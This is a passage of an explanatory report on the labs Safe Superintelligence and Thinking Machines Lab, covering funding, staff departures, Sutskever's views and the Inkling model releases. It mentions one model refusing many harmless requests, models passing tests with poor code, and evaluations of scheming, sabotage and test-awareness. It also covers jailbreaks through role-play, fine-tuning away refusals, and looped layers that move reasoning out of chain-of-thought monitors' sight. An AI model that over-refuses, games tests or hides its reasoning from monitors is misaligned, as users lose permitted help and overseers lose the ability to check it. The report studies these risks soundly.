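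SSI's valuation had risen more than sixfold in seven months, although the company had no revenue and had published no results. Investors may have seen some of its work privately. Otherwise, they had to judge the company mainly by Sutskever's record, which includes AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that led much of the field to adopt neural networks, and the GPT models behind ChatGPT.

Meta then tried to buy the company. Sutskever told Patel that he said no, but that "my former cofounder in some sense said yes". Gross left on 29 June 2025 and went to work on AI at Meta. On 3 July, SSI published a message in which Sutskever told staff and investors that he was now formally chief executive and that Levy was president. He wrote that he was "flattered" by the interest from possible buyers, but that SSI had the computing power and the people it needed and knew what to do.

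Patel pointed out that a founder would be unlikely to leave a company that was making many breakthroughs. Sutskever answered that the move had given Gross "a lot of near-term liquidity" and that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because Gross must have compared Meta's offer with what he expected his share of SSI to be worth. Still, the technical team already reported to Sutskever when Gross was chief executive, so a researcher's departure would have been a worse sign than Gross's. Sutskever could also refuse Meta more easily than most founders because he still had his stake in OpenAI.

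### What Sutskever thinks current models lack

Sutskever began the interview by saying he was puzzled that AI models did very well on difficult tests yet had much less effect on the economy than one would expect from their scores. He gave the example of a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model fixes it but introduces a second bug, and when the programmer complains about that one, it brings back the first.

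Sutskever suspected that the way companies train models was part of the cause. In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns from an enormous amount of text, and developers hardly have to choose what to include because they want nearly all of it. In reinforcement learning, the later stage, the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each result. Developers do have to choose these tasks, and Sutskever thought they often took inspiration from the tests on which they wanted the model to look good.

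He compared the result to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while a second student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever said models were like the first student, to an even greater degree.

He said the underlying weakness was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are much worse at applying what they learned in one situation to a different one. They need far more examples than a person does, and it is harder to teach them what you want. A researcher can train a junior colleague by showing them some code and talking through a problem, without devising a score for each step.

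Sutskever accepted that evolution explains much of how people learn skills involving sight and movement from so few examples. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because humans inherited excellent vision. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them specifically. He therefore concluded that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

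The argument makes it plausible that there is a better way to learn, but does not prove it. People may do mathematics with abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as language and a sense of space, in which case some of their advantage would still be inherited. Sutskever himself said that matching human learning could also be harder than he hoped if individual brain cells do more computing than scientists think.

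Part of the answer may be a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model might take thousands of steps towards a solution and learn nothing until it receives a score at the end. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. With a good value function, a model could likewise abandon a hopeless approach early and learn to avoid it.

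Sutskever thought human emotions might act as a value function. He described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. But Sutskever did not think a value function was the main thing missing, because a model could learn the same things without one, "just more slowly".

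When Patel asked what would make models generalize as people do, Sutskever said he had "a lot of opinions" but that circumstances made them hard to discuss. His account of the problem is detailed enough for other researchers to argue with, but he would not describe the solution SSI depends on, so nobody outside the company can assess it.

SSI is only partly insulated from competition. It has no product to defend, but a rival could still copy its ideas. Sutskever expected that when one company succeeded, the others would learn from its product that something different was possible and try to work out how it was done.

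### A return to research

Sutskever divided the recent history of AI into rough periods. From about 2012 to 2020, researchers tried many ideas. From about 2020 to 2025, they mostly scaled up one recipe, training larger models on more data with more computing power. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment. They knew a bigger model would be better, whereas a research project might find nothing.

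But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models could do. He thought the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He complained that scaling had left the industry with more companies than ideas.

This view of history suits a small lab, because important ideas have not always needed the largest computers. AlexNet ran on two graphics processors. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A lab with 50 promising ideas and little computing power might not be able to tell which one was the next transformer.

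Sutskever replied that SSI was less outmatched than it looked. It had raised $3 billion by then, and he said its rivals, which had raised much more, spent a lot of their money on running models for customers and on engineers and sales staff. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI alone was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever said that such companies divided their computing power among many projects. That narrows the gap, but he gave no figures for how much.

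He also said that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He soon clarified on X that scaling would keep producing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). The qualified version has held up better, since AI capabilities have improved rapidly at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, though that progress does not settle whether their models learn as efficiently as people do. He predicted that a system that could learn as well as a human, and then surpass one, was five to 20 years away.

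### A superintelligent student

Sutskever had also moved away from the usual idea of superintelligence as a machine that can already do every job. He argued that even humans fall short of this standard, because they start with a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge. They make up for it through continual learning, which models cannot do if their training is fixed at release.

Sutskever imagined producing "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". It would know little at first, and its owners would send it out to learn a job, such as programming or medicine, by trial and error. It would therefore not be a finished product when it was released.

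Patel said that copies of one model could learn different jobs throughout the economy and then combine what they had learned, which human workers cannot do. He said the combined model might be superintelligent in practice even if it never redesigned itself. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible in that case, though he expected regulation and the size of the world to affect its speed.

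Patel also worried that the first company with such a learner would take over every kind of work. Sutskever expected companies to specialise, because each would have put a great deal of computing power and experience into becoming excellent in one area, and the others would not want to repeat the effort. Patel replied that a company with a big enough lead could have a separate copy of the learner learn each job. Sutskever called this a valid argument, but his "strong intuition" was that it would not happen.

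Continual learning makes the founders' promise about safety harder to keep. A developer can test a fixed model before release and expect it to behave in much the same way afterwards, but a model that keeps learning may pick up bad habits from its work or lose restraints it learned earlier. To keep safety "ahead", SSI would need confidence in how the model learns as well as in how it behaves at release.

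### What the AI should care about

Sutskever proposed building an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically", meaning all beings that can feel. He thought this might be easier than building one that cared only about people, because the AI would be sentient too. Humans feel some empathy for animals, which he attributed to the brain modelling others with the same circuits it uses to model itself. An AI might come to care about other sentient beings in the same way.

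The proposal depends on the AI being sentient, and Sutskever claimed it will be without arguing for it. Modelling others also may not lead the AI to care about them, since a person can understand someone's feelings and still exploit them.

Patel also objected that if AIs are sentient, there may eventually be trillions of them, and an AI that cared about all sentient life might give humans very little weight. Sutskever admitted that his criterion might not be the best one, but he wanted it on a short list of ideas for companies to consider when they reached that point. He added that it would help if somebody could cap the power of the strongest systems, though he did not know how. He said that if an extremely powerful system single-mindedly pursued even a sensible goal, "we might not like the results".

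Sutskever said that in the long run, if everyone had an AI that earned their money and represented them in politics, people might do no more than approve its reports. He thought they could stay involved by connecting their brains to AI with an advanced version of Neuralink, Musk's brain implant, though he said twice that he did not like this solution.

The stronger part of Sutskever's case links safety to his main research question, how models generalize. Aligning an AI is difficult partly because its grasp of human values is fragile and may fail in situations unlike those in its training. He suggested that this fragility is another case of unreliable generalization. If he is right, the same discovery could make a model both more capable and easier to align, which would explain why SSI wants one team to work on both problems.

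But a model that generalizes well might understand human values perfectly and still not act on them. Sutskever distinguished between learning values and pursuing them, and thought better generalization might help with both. He said questions about its effect were "still unanswerable".

### Second thoughts about the straight shot

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot to superintelligence, Sutskever said, "Maybe." He still saw much merit in staying out of the market, where competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs, but he gave two reasons the plan might change. The first, a practical one, was that the research might take a long time. Venture capital funds usually aim to return money to their investors within about ten years, and his forecast of five to 20 years extends well beyond that.

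The second reason was that, over the previous year, he had come to place more importance on companies releasing AI "incrementally and in advance". He had decided that people, including most of those who work on AI, cannot imagine a much more powerful system until they see one. He compared this to a young person trying to imagine being old and frail. He thought watching an AI do remarkable things would affect people far more than reading an essay about powerful AI.

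He expected that experience to change behaviour. He thought companies dismissed the danger because current models still made mistakes and so did not feel powerful. Once models felt powerful, he predicted, companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety, fierce rivals would work together on it, and governments and the public would want to act. He pointed to a first small collaboration between OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that this had begun.

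Patel's further argument for gradual release was that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mainly because people used them, found faults and corrected them. He saw no reason why superintelligence should be different. Sutskever replied that he had always imagined a gradual release, even with a straight shot, and that the plan concerned only "the first thing that you get out of the door". He did not address the point about finding faults.

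That reply understates the change. In June 2024 the founders had promised a single product, a safe superintelligence. By November 2025 Sutskever was willing to consider releasing something weaker first so that the world could prepare. This brought him closer to OpenAI, which had long defended its releases partly by arguing that society needed time to adapt. When Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman had also stressed a tight feedback loop, which is closer to Patel's argument about faults than to Sutskever's about public awareness.

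Sutskever said that his change of mind "may" affect SSI's plans, but he did not announce a new policy. He predicted that all the leading companies would eventually adopt similar strategies for alignment, and he told Patel that SSI's main distinction was its technical approach, which was still secret. This was a considerable shift of emphasis from 2024, when the founders had presented their business model as a large part of what made the company safe.

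### Nvidia's investment

On 27 July 2026 SSI and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced a long-term partnership. NVIDIA (2026) said that it had made a "substantial investment" in SSI and would give it access to Vera Rubin, its newest computing platform. Together these would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. SSI has not published how much computing power it had before, so outsiders cannot tell how large the new total will be.

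Nvidia did not disclose the sum either. Bloomberg reported that it was $5 billion, according to Verdict. That would bring the total from three rounds to about $8 billion for a company with roughly 50 employees. The companies gave no new valuation, so the $32 billion from April 2025 remains the latest public figure.

In the announcement, Sutskever said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up." Eight months earlier, he had told Patel that SSI had enough computing power to prove that its ideas were correct, but that building the very best system takes much more. The deal could equally mean that SSI has finished testing an idea and wants to build a large model with it, or that the tests turned out to need more computing power than he expected.

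Nvidia said that it invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. This is the closest thing to an outside check that SSI has made public, and Nvidia's engineers are well qualified to judge such work. But Nvidia also sells chips to AI companies, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that SSI would probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. If so, much of the money will return to Nvidia as sales, which makes its investment weaker evidence about the research than the same sum from an investor with nothing to sell. Nvidia did not comment on whether SSI's safety work was ahead of its capabilities.

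In the same announcement, SSI still described itself as a straight-shot lab with one goal and one product. Either Sutskever's second thoughts had not changed the plan, or the company had reused its standard description. He had softened his position in the Patel interview in November 2025, but FutureSearch's timeline mistakenly dates the interview to July 2026, which makes the shift appear to coincide with the deal.

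### The model that did not appear in August

In early August, a few days after the Nvidia deal, Gavin Baker said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that SSI would release its first model that month, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). Baker's firm, Atreides Management, had invested in SSI.

The rumour grew on 25 August, when Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just gained access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year. He did not name the model, but readers guessed that it came from SSI because his firm was an investor. On the same day the AI commentator Andrew Curran, who also did not name SSI, passed on what he called unverified talk of a breakthrough in continual learning at a lab outside the leading group.

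By 26 August, Globes was reporting Baker's prediction as a launch "by early next week", along with claims about how the model worked. In an ordinary language model, training sets the weights, the numbers that determine its answers. The model holds a user's document in a temporary window and loses the text when the conversation ends. SSI's model could supposedly update its weights while reading, and so keep what it learned. According to unnamed experts, SSI had also stopped these updates from erasing older knowledge or weakening the model's safety training.

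All of this is rumour. The most vivid evidence in the article is a post by a University of Toronto researcher describing a model that seemed to know everything he had written in 15 years, which he attributed only to an anonymous company. The description matches the kind of learner Sutskever had discussed with Patel, but this is weak support because the interview had been public for nine months and anyone inventing a rumour about SSI would have chosen continual learning.

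Baker and Casado were better placed than most to know SSI's plans, but their firms also stood to gain from excitement about the company. Globes wrote, without identifying its source, that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. If this is true, investors were applying the pressure that the founders had hoped to avoid by having no customers.

SSI launched nothing in August. FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) found that by 14 November the company had still released no model, paper or demonstration, and had posted nothing on its updates page since the Nvidia deal. No release was known by early December either. Baker may have been wrong about the plan, or SSI may have changed it. The company has not commented publicly on his prediction.

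In August, FutureSearch put the chance of SSI releasing or announcing anything in 2026 at 38 percent. By mid-November it had cut this to 5 percent, reasoning that a lab that has just arranged for ten times as much computing power is probably at the start of a long training run. It thought the first release would most likely be a research paper or a demonstration, but it gave a 42 percent chance that SSI would show the public nothing before the end of 2028.

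## Thinking Machines Lab, 2024 to 2026

Murati took nearly the opposite course to Sutskever. Her company, Thinking Machines Lab, sells tools, publishes research and gives away trained models. She recruited staff in the months after she left OpenAI, and announced the company on 18 February 2025.

In its launch statement, the company argued that AI had improved much faster than people's understanding of it. It said that knowledge of how to train the best systems was concentrated in a few laboratories, and that people outside them found it hard to adapt those systems to their own needs. The company planned to build AI that customers could customise and that would work alongside people, instead of concentrating only on systems that act alone. It also promised to publish its research and code often.

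The company said the best safety measures came from combining proactive research with careful real-world testing. It promised to prevent misuse while leaving users as free as possible, to share what it learned with other companies, and to give outside researchers code, data and model specifications (documents that describe how a model should behave).

This approach suits frequent, minor faults better than the rare, irreversible disasters that Sutskever wants to prevent. It also works best when the developer can correct a model after release. Murati's company later gave up that ability for some of its models by publishing their weights, which made testing before release much more important.

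### Former colleagues and $2 billion

About 30 researchers and engineers had joined by the launch, about 20 of them from OpenAI. The best known, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, became chief scientist. He had left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024 and stayed there about six months. Barret Zoph, who had left OpenAI soon after Murati, became chief technology officer. Former OpenAI vice president Lilian Weng and former OpenAI researcher Luke Metz also joined the founding team. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, became an adviser.

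In July 2025 the company completed a $2 billion funding round at a valuation of $12 billion. Andreessen Horowitz, which had also backed Safe Superintelligence, led the round. Other investors included the rival chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, the network equipment company Cisco and the trading firm Jane Street. The government of Albania, where Murati was born, invested $10 million, which required it to amend its budget.

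Like Safe Superintelligence's backers, these investors were paying mainly for people, so the company was vulnerable if those people left.

### Tinker

Thinking Machines Lab released its first product, Tinker, on 1 October 2025. Customers use it to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the work they want done. Written instructions can also change a model's behavior, but they don't change its weights and often fail to produce a consistent new skill. Fine-tuning a large model normally requires many expensive chips and engineers who can keep them working together.

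With Tinker, the customer supplies the data, writes the training program, and chooses the loss function, the formula that scores the model's answers during training. Thinking Machines runs the program on its own computers. Tinker keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of additional ones, a technique called LoRA. This lowers the cost because customers can share the same large model, each with their own small set of added weights.

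Just before the launch, Schulman and his colleagues published experiments in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning in many common situations. Rivals could also use the results, so the company was keeping its promise about research even when that research supported a product it was about to sell.

Tinker reflects the launch statement most clearly, because the customer decides what the model should learn. Customers need someone who can write a training program and prepare good data, although the company describes Tinker as a way for anyone to customise models. A hospital or school without such a person would need to hire one.

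### Zoph's departure

Andrew Tulloch, another co-founder, left for Meta the same month. The Wall Street Journal had reported that summer that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, tried to buy the company and then tried to recruit its staff when Murati refused.

A more damaging loss followed on 14 January 2026, when Murati announced on X that the company had parted ways with Zoph. She replaced him as chief technology officer with Soumith Chintala, who had helped create PyTorch, software that many researchers use to build AI models. Within about an hour, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that Zoph was returning to OpenAI. Metz and Sam Schoenholz, another early member of Murati's team, were going with him. More employees left in the days that followed.

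The two companies disagreed about why Zoph left. According to WIRED, Simo wrote in a memo to OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that she fired him on Wednesday.

A person close to Thinking Machines gave WIRED a different explanation, that Zoph had shared confidential company information with competitors. WIRED could not confirm the accusation, which remains unproven and came from an unnamed source on one side of the dispute. Simo wrote that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns about Zoph, but this is also weak evidence because OpenAI had just hired him and had reason to defend him.

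Simo also said publicly that the hiring had been under way for several weeks. If so, OpenAI was recruiting Zoph while he was still Murati's chief technology officer, and his conversation with her on Monday came late in the process. She could reasonably have lost trust in him over that, even if he never shared anything confidential.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that there was also a dispute over authority, and that Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz met Murati together on the Monday, told her they disagreed with the company's direction, and wanted Zoph to have the final say on technical decisions. That would explain why three people left at once, which an accusation against Zoph alone does not. Murati holds a deciding vote on the company's board, so she did not have to agree.

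There is much less evidence about these events than about the OpenAI board crisis. It consists of brief announcements, a memo and press reports with unnamed sources, and nobody is known to have answered detailed questions about the events under oath. It is fairly clear that Murati ended Zoph's employment and that he already had another job lined up. It is still disputed whether she did so because of misconduct, his plan to leave or the argument over control.

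### Nvidia's chips and a model that listens

Two months later, on 10 March, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced a partnership with Nvidia to greatly expand its computing power by installing at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The companies said Nvidia had also made a "significant investment" but did not give the sum. Murati said the deal would help her company build "AI that people can shape and make their own".

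In May the company previewed its interaction models, which reflect the other half of its launch statement, on working with people. AI Engineering Signal's *Issue #36* (2026) describes the first, TML-Interaction-Small, as designed to listen while it speaks.

Most voice assistants take turns with the user, relying on a separate component called voice activity detection to pass the recording to the model once the user falls silent. The assistant can therefore mistake a pause for the end of a sentence, and it handles interruptions badly. A model that keeps listening while it speaks could respond to a correction partway through its answer. AI Engineering Signal predicted that this would make the separate detector obsolete, but it was writing about a preview, before many developers had built anything with it.

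### Inkling

On 15 July 2026 the company released Inkling, its first general-purpose model with open weights. Under its Apache 2.0 licence, anyone may download the trained parameters, change them and use the result commercially. The company trained it on 45 trillion tokens, which are small pieces of text, images, audio and video. Inkling accepts text, images and sound, and replies in text.

Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning much of it consists of smaller networks called experts. For each token, it uses six of 256 experts, plus two others that are always active. This design lets a model store a great deal of information while keeping the computation needed for each answer closer to that of a much smaller model.

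In *Inkling* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab called its Inkling model "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed" and recommended it as a base for customisation. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 77.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software, compared with 80.2 percent for the Chinese open model Kimi K2.6 and 95 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

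To demonstrate customisation, the company asked Inkling to fine-tune itself into a model that never uses the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training data and test, ran the job on Tinker and loaded the new weights. The task was trivial, but it shows why a customer might want to change a model's weights, since instructions alone could not reliably produce the behaviour.

A less demanding customer could still be better off using a stronger model without training it. Customers who want to fine-tune can choose Kimi K2.6 on Tinker instead of Inkling. Thinking Machines can earn money in either case, which may explain why it was frank about Inkling's limits.

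Running Inkling privately is also expensive. The full version needs two terabytes of memory, or eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and a compressed version needs four of the chips. A university or a medium-sized company might be able to afford that, but few individuals could, so most people who use Inkling will have to rent access from Thinking Machines or another provider.

Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the final phase of Inkling's training used data generated by other companies' open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Thinking Machines says it trained Inkling from scratch. Both can be true, because a developer can start with untrained weights and still train the model partly on another model's answers.

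### The safety tests

Before the release, Thinking Machines tested how Inkling behaved in ordinary conversation and whether it could help someone cause serious harm. The conversation tests covered flattery, manipulation, emotional dependence and the encouragement of delusions, including in long conversations, where problems may appear only gradually. The harm tests covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company also looked for signs that the model might deceive people or sabotage their work, and found it "materially below frontier capabilities" in this area.

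The model card gives numerical safety results for only two sets of tests, FORTRESS and StrongREJECT. FORTRESS contains harmful requests that experts wrote to get past a model's defences, along with harmless requests that resemble them. A model should refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones. StrongREJECT tests whether a model refuses clearly forbidden requests. The company ran the same tests on a smaller version of the model. It released that version's weights on 30 July and published the *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) with them.

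| Model | Weights | FORTRESS, harmful requests | FORTRESS, harmless requests | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Inkling-Small | Open | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

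Higher scores are better in every column. Inkling resisted harmful requests about as well as Nvidia's open model and far better than DeepSeek's. Claude Fable 5 was much harder to misuse but did badly on the harmless requests, so Inkling's lower score partly reflects a different balance between caution and usefulness. The models scored nearly the same on StrongREJECT.

These figures measure whether a model refuses to help, which matters less for an open-weights model than for a hosted one. Anyone who downloads Inkling can fine-tune it until it stops refusing. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company's release policy statement from the end of July, acknowledges that refusals are not a durable safeguard.

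Thinking Machines Lab therefore trained versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested how much they could help with weapons and cyberattacks. The company said the models provided nothing new compared with existing open models. This is the most relevant test it ran, because it imitates what a determined attacker would do. But the company published no scores from it, so readers cannot see how close the result was or how hard the testers tried to draw out the models' abilities.

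Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI studied conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tested for help with weapons and cyberattacks. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could detect when it was being tested. According to the company, none of them found that Inkling would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open models. The company also said that where the testers compared safeguards, they did not find Inkling's to be meaningfully weaker.

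Giving four specialist groups early access is a serious effort for a company's first model, but the company's own summary of their work gives little detail. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the card "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs" and thought the accompanying document on training data contained almost nothing of interest. The criticism is fair because the company promised at its launch to share how it makes AI safe.

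The company disclosed that Inkling sometimes goes along with harmful requests when a user disguises them as role-play or phrases them indirectly. The company advises developers to add separate filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard, to screen the model's inputs and outputs. However, a person who wants harmful answers will leave the filters out.

### Weights that nobody can recall

If OpenAI or Anthropic discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model, it can restrict or withdraw the model. Thinking Machines cannot do this with copies of Inkling that other people have downloaded. The company accepts this objection and says that "release is irreversible".

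Thinking Machines Lab's policy statement gives a current example of the risk of publishing model weights. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and had written programs to exploit them. Defenders could use such a model to repair software sooner, but attackers could use it to break into systems not yet repaired. Thinking Machines Lab does not claim to know which side would gain more, and concludes that publishing weights indiscriminately would be unsafe.

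It proposes releasing a strong model in stages. The company might first let trusted defenders use the model on its own servers to find and fix weaknesses. It could then let vetted groups fine-tune the model there, give safety researchers access to its inner workings, and open a monitored service to the public. At each stage it would "choose the most open option the evidence supports". It would publish the weights last, if at all.

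In this plan, Tinker gives customers much of the freedom of open weights by letting them fine-tune models, but the company still holds the models, can monitor how people use them and can cut customers off. The company admits that Tinker is easier to misuse than a service that only answers questions, but it is harder to misuse than a downloaded model.

The company also hopes to remove some dangers from the models themselves. It suspects that certain dangerous abilities depend on specific facts, such as the protocols and reagents in a biology paper, which a model learns from particular documents. A developer could leave those documents out of the training data. In early experiments, other researchers reduced models' dangerous knowledge this way without harming unrelated abilities. The company concedes that a sufficiently capable model might work out the missing facts. The method also seems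 less promising for preventing cyberattacks, because finding a flaw and fixing it require many of the same skills.

There is a good case for publishing at least some models. Researchers studied open weights and learned how easily people can remove a model's refusals. Companies that use only closed models have to trust the developer's judgement about what those models should do. If nobody outside a few laboratories can train or inspect a strong model, those laboratories will have a great deal of power.

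But a mistake still can't be undone, even though releasing in stages makes one less likely. The company points out that a model it holds back may become safer to publish as defences improve. A model it has already published can become more dangerous if people find better ways to use it or combine it with new tools, and testing before release can only partly anticipate that.

The company also judged Inkling against what others had released, asking whether it would add material risk beyond existing open models. That test makes sense for a model weaker than several already available, since withholding it would protect almost nobody. But if every developer applies the same test, each can release a model slightly stronger than the last and truthfully call the difference small. The company recognises that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier. It has promised a fuller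 policy that will include stop conditions, but has not yet said what evidence would make it stop.

### Inkling 2 Small

The policy became harder to apply when the company introduced a stronger second generation of models. On 5 November it launched Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters and uses 17 billion for each token. The company had trained it on hundreds of thousands of long programming tasks. Because poor code can still pass a test, an AI grader also judged how the model had approached many of these tasks.

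Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave the model 31 points on its index of general ability, 18 more than Inkling-Small. The benchmarking firm said it would be the highest-scoring open model from outside China once its weights were released. Its hallucination rate fell from 61 to 27 percent, mostly because it declined to answer more often, while the share of questions it answered correctly rose only from 32 to 34 percent. It produced about four times as much text per task as its predecessor.

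The company did not publish the model's weights at first and offered the model only through Tinker. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), it said it intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The plan followed the company's July policy and allowed for outside testing before the weights were published, which could not be undone.

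However, customers could fine-tune the model from the first day, while outside testing was still going on. The company had also tried out early versions on the programming service OpenCode under the name Fledge-Alpha. Early access is consistent with the company's belief in learning from use, and it could have withdrawn that access if something had gone wrong. But it planned to release the weights only about a week after launch, which left little time to notice how people misused the model or to prepare defenses.

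It is unclear whether the company kept to that timetable. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), a listing in a software directory, says that Inkling 2 Small came out on Tinker first and calls the later Mini "the one a team can download and run itself". That could mean the larger model's weights were still unavailable on 20 November, or only that most teams lack the hardware to run it.

### Inkling 2 Mini

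The company published the weights of Inkling 2 Mini at launch, on 20 November, without a closed stage first. The model has 26.4 billion parameters and takes up about 20 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on a good laptop. The company's researchers ran it offline on a MacBook during a flight, and it built a simple flight simulator in a few minutes.

An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once, but Inkling 2 Mini loops through some of its layers to perform better for its size. It runs the middle 12 of its 24 layers three times, so each token goes through 48 steps of processing. Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, reported that a version without loops cost 7.5 percent less to train but needed 140 percent more computing power to run at the same level of performance.

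Looping may make a model harder to supervise. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. A looped model can do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. Thinking Machines Lab raised this problem in *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) and published experiments on it.

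For these experiments, the company built a research model that could run through its middle layers a variable number of times. It measured the longest tasks the model could complete without writing down any reasoning, based on how long a person would need to do them. These tasks would take a person 16 seconds when the model made one pass and 37 seconds when it made three. As the company added passes, the model's written reasoning became shorter but stayed readable, and the model did not become more likely to sabotage its work.

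A model that can silently do 37 seconds' worth of human thinking is unlikely to hide an elaborate plan. But the figure more than doubled with two extra passes, and that trend is more worrying than the number itself. On a separate test of step-by-step reasoning, the model kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it had used in training. A larger looped model might be able to conceal much more. The company has released the research model as well, which lets other people investigate this, as it promised at its launch, but also gives them a design they could scale up.

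There is no clear evidence that outsiders tested the Mini before its weights became public. The company ran the monitoring experiments itself, and TrustList's description of the model card mentions only internal safety tests. The company's policy does not require every model to go through every stage, and the Mini is considerably weaker than Inkling 2 Small. It solved 48.2 percent of tasks on DeepSWE, a programming test, compared with 72.1 percent for the larger model.

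Under the same policy, though, the company is supposed to consider whether a model makes harmful abilities easier to use, even if it adds no new ones. The Mini can run offline on a laptop, with no provider monitoring its use, and the company says it beats every other open model with fewer than 100 billion parameters on that programming test. These features make the Mini appealing, but they are also good reasons to have had outsiders test it first.

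### The next funding round

The company has been trying to raise far more money than it did in 2025. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* cited a person with knowledge of the talks who said the company was seeking at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, before counting the new money. Accel, an existing investor, was in talks to lead the round.

The target may be much higher. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) cited a report in The Information that put it at $5 billion to $6 billion, with about half from Nvidia. In November the Chinese outlet DoNews published a machine-written brief, *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*. According to its headline, the company had raised $5 billion, but according to its text, the company was only seeking that amount, and earlier talks at a $50 billion valuation had collapsed.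 An automated summary is a poor source for either claim, and none of these reports establishes that a round has closed.

A valuation of $40 billion would be more than three times the July 2025 valuation, despite the departure of three co-founders since then. The company now has products and about 100 employees, so investors have more to judge than they did when they were betting almost entirely on the team. But as with Safe Superintelligence, any money from Nvidia would be weaker evidence of the company's worth, because Nvidia also sells it chips.

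## How far the crisis explains the two labs

The board crisis probably did a lot to end Sutskever's career at OpenAI, but it explains much less about what Safe Superintelligence (SSI) or Thinking Machines Lab does. Sutskever and Murati both left OpenAI within a year of the crisis, and Sutskever then founded SSI and Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab. Calling the labs results of the crisis could mean that it made the two of them leave, set the labs' research aims, determined who controls the companies, or determined who joined them.

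### Why the founders left

Sutskever lost his board seat in the crisis, and afterwards his team found it even harder to get computing power. If Altman's dismissal had succeeded, Sutskever would have remained a director and chief scientist under a chief executive he had helped to choose, and would have had little reason to take a new idea elsewhere. His stated reason for leaving, "a big new vision", is compatible with this explanation.

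Sutskever does not seem to have cut off contact with Altman or Brockman, though. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he estimated that he had last spoken to Altman ten months to a year earlier, and to Brockman about a year and a quarter earlier. If those estimates are right, he spoke to both men after resigning, and to Altman after founding a competitor. This is only slight evidence against a bitter break, because former colleagues can have business to discuss, especially when one owns billions of dollars' worth of shares in the other's company.

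Murati's departure is harder to attribute to the crisis. She got her old job back and kept it for ten months. She had complained about Altman in writing in 2022, and she testified that the problems continued after his return, so she could have left because of them even if the board had never acted. The crisis may have made her position more awkward, particularly once The New York Times reported her part in it, but she stayed for six months after that report.

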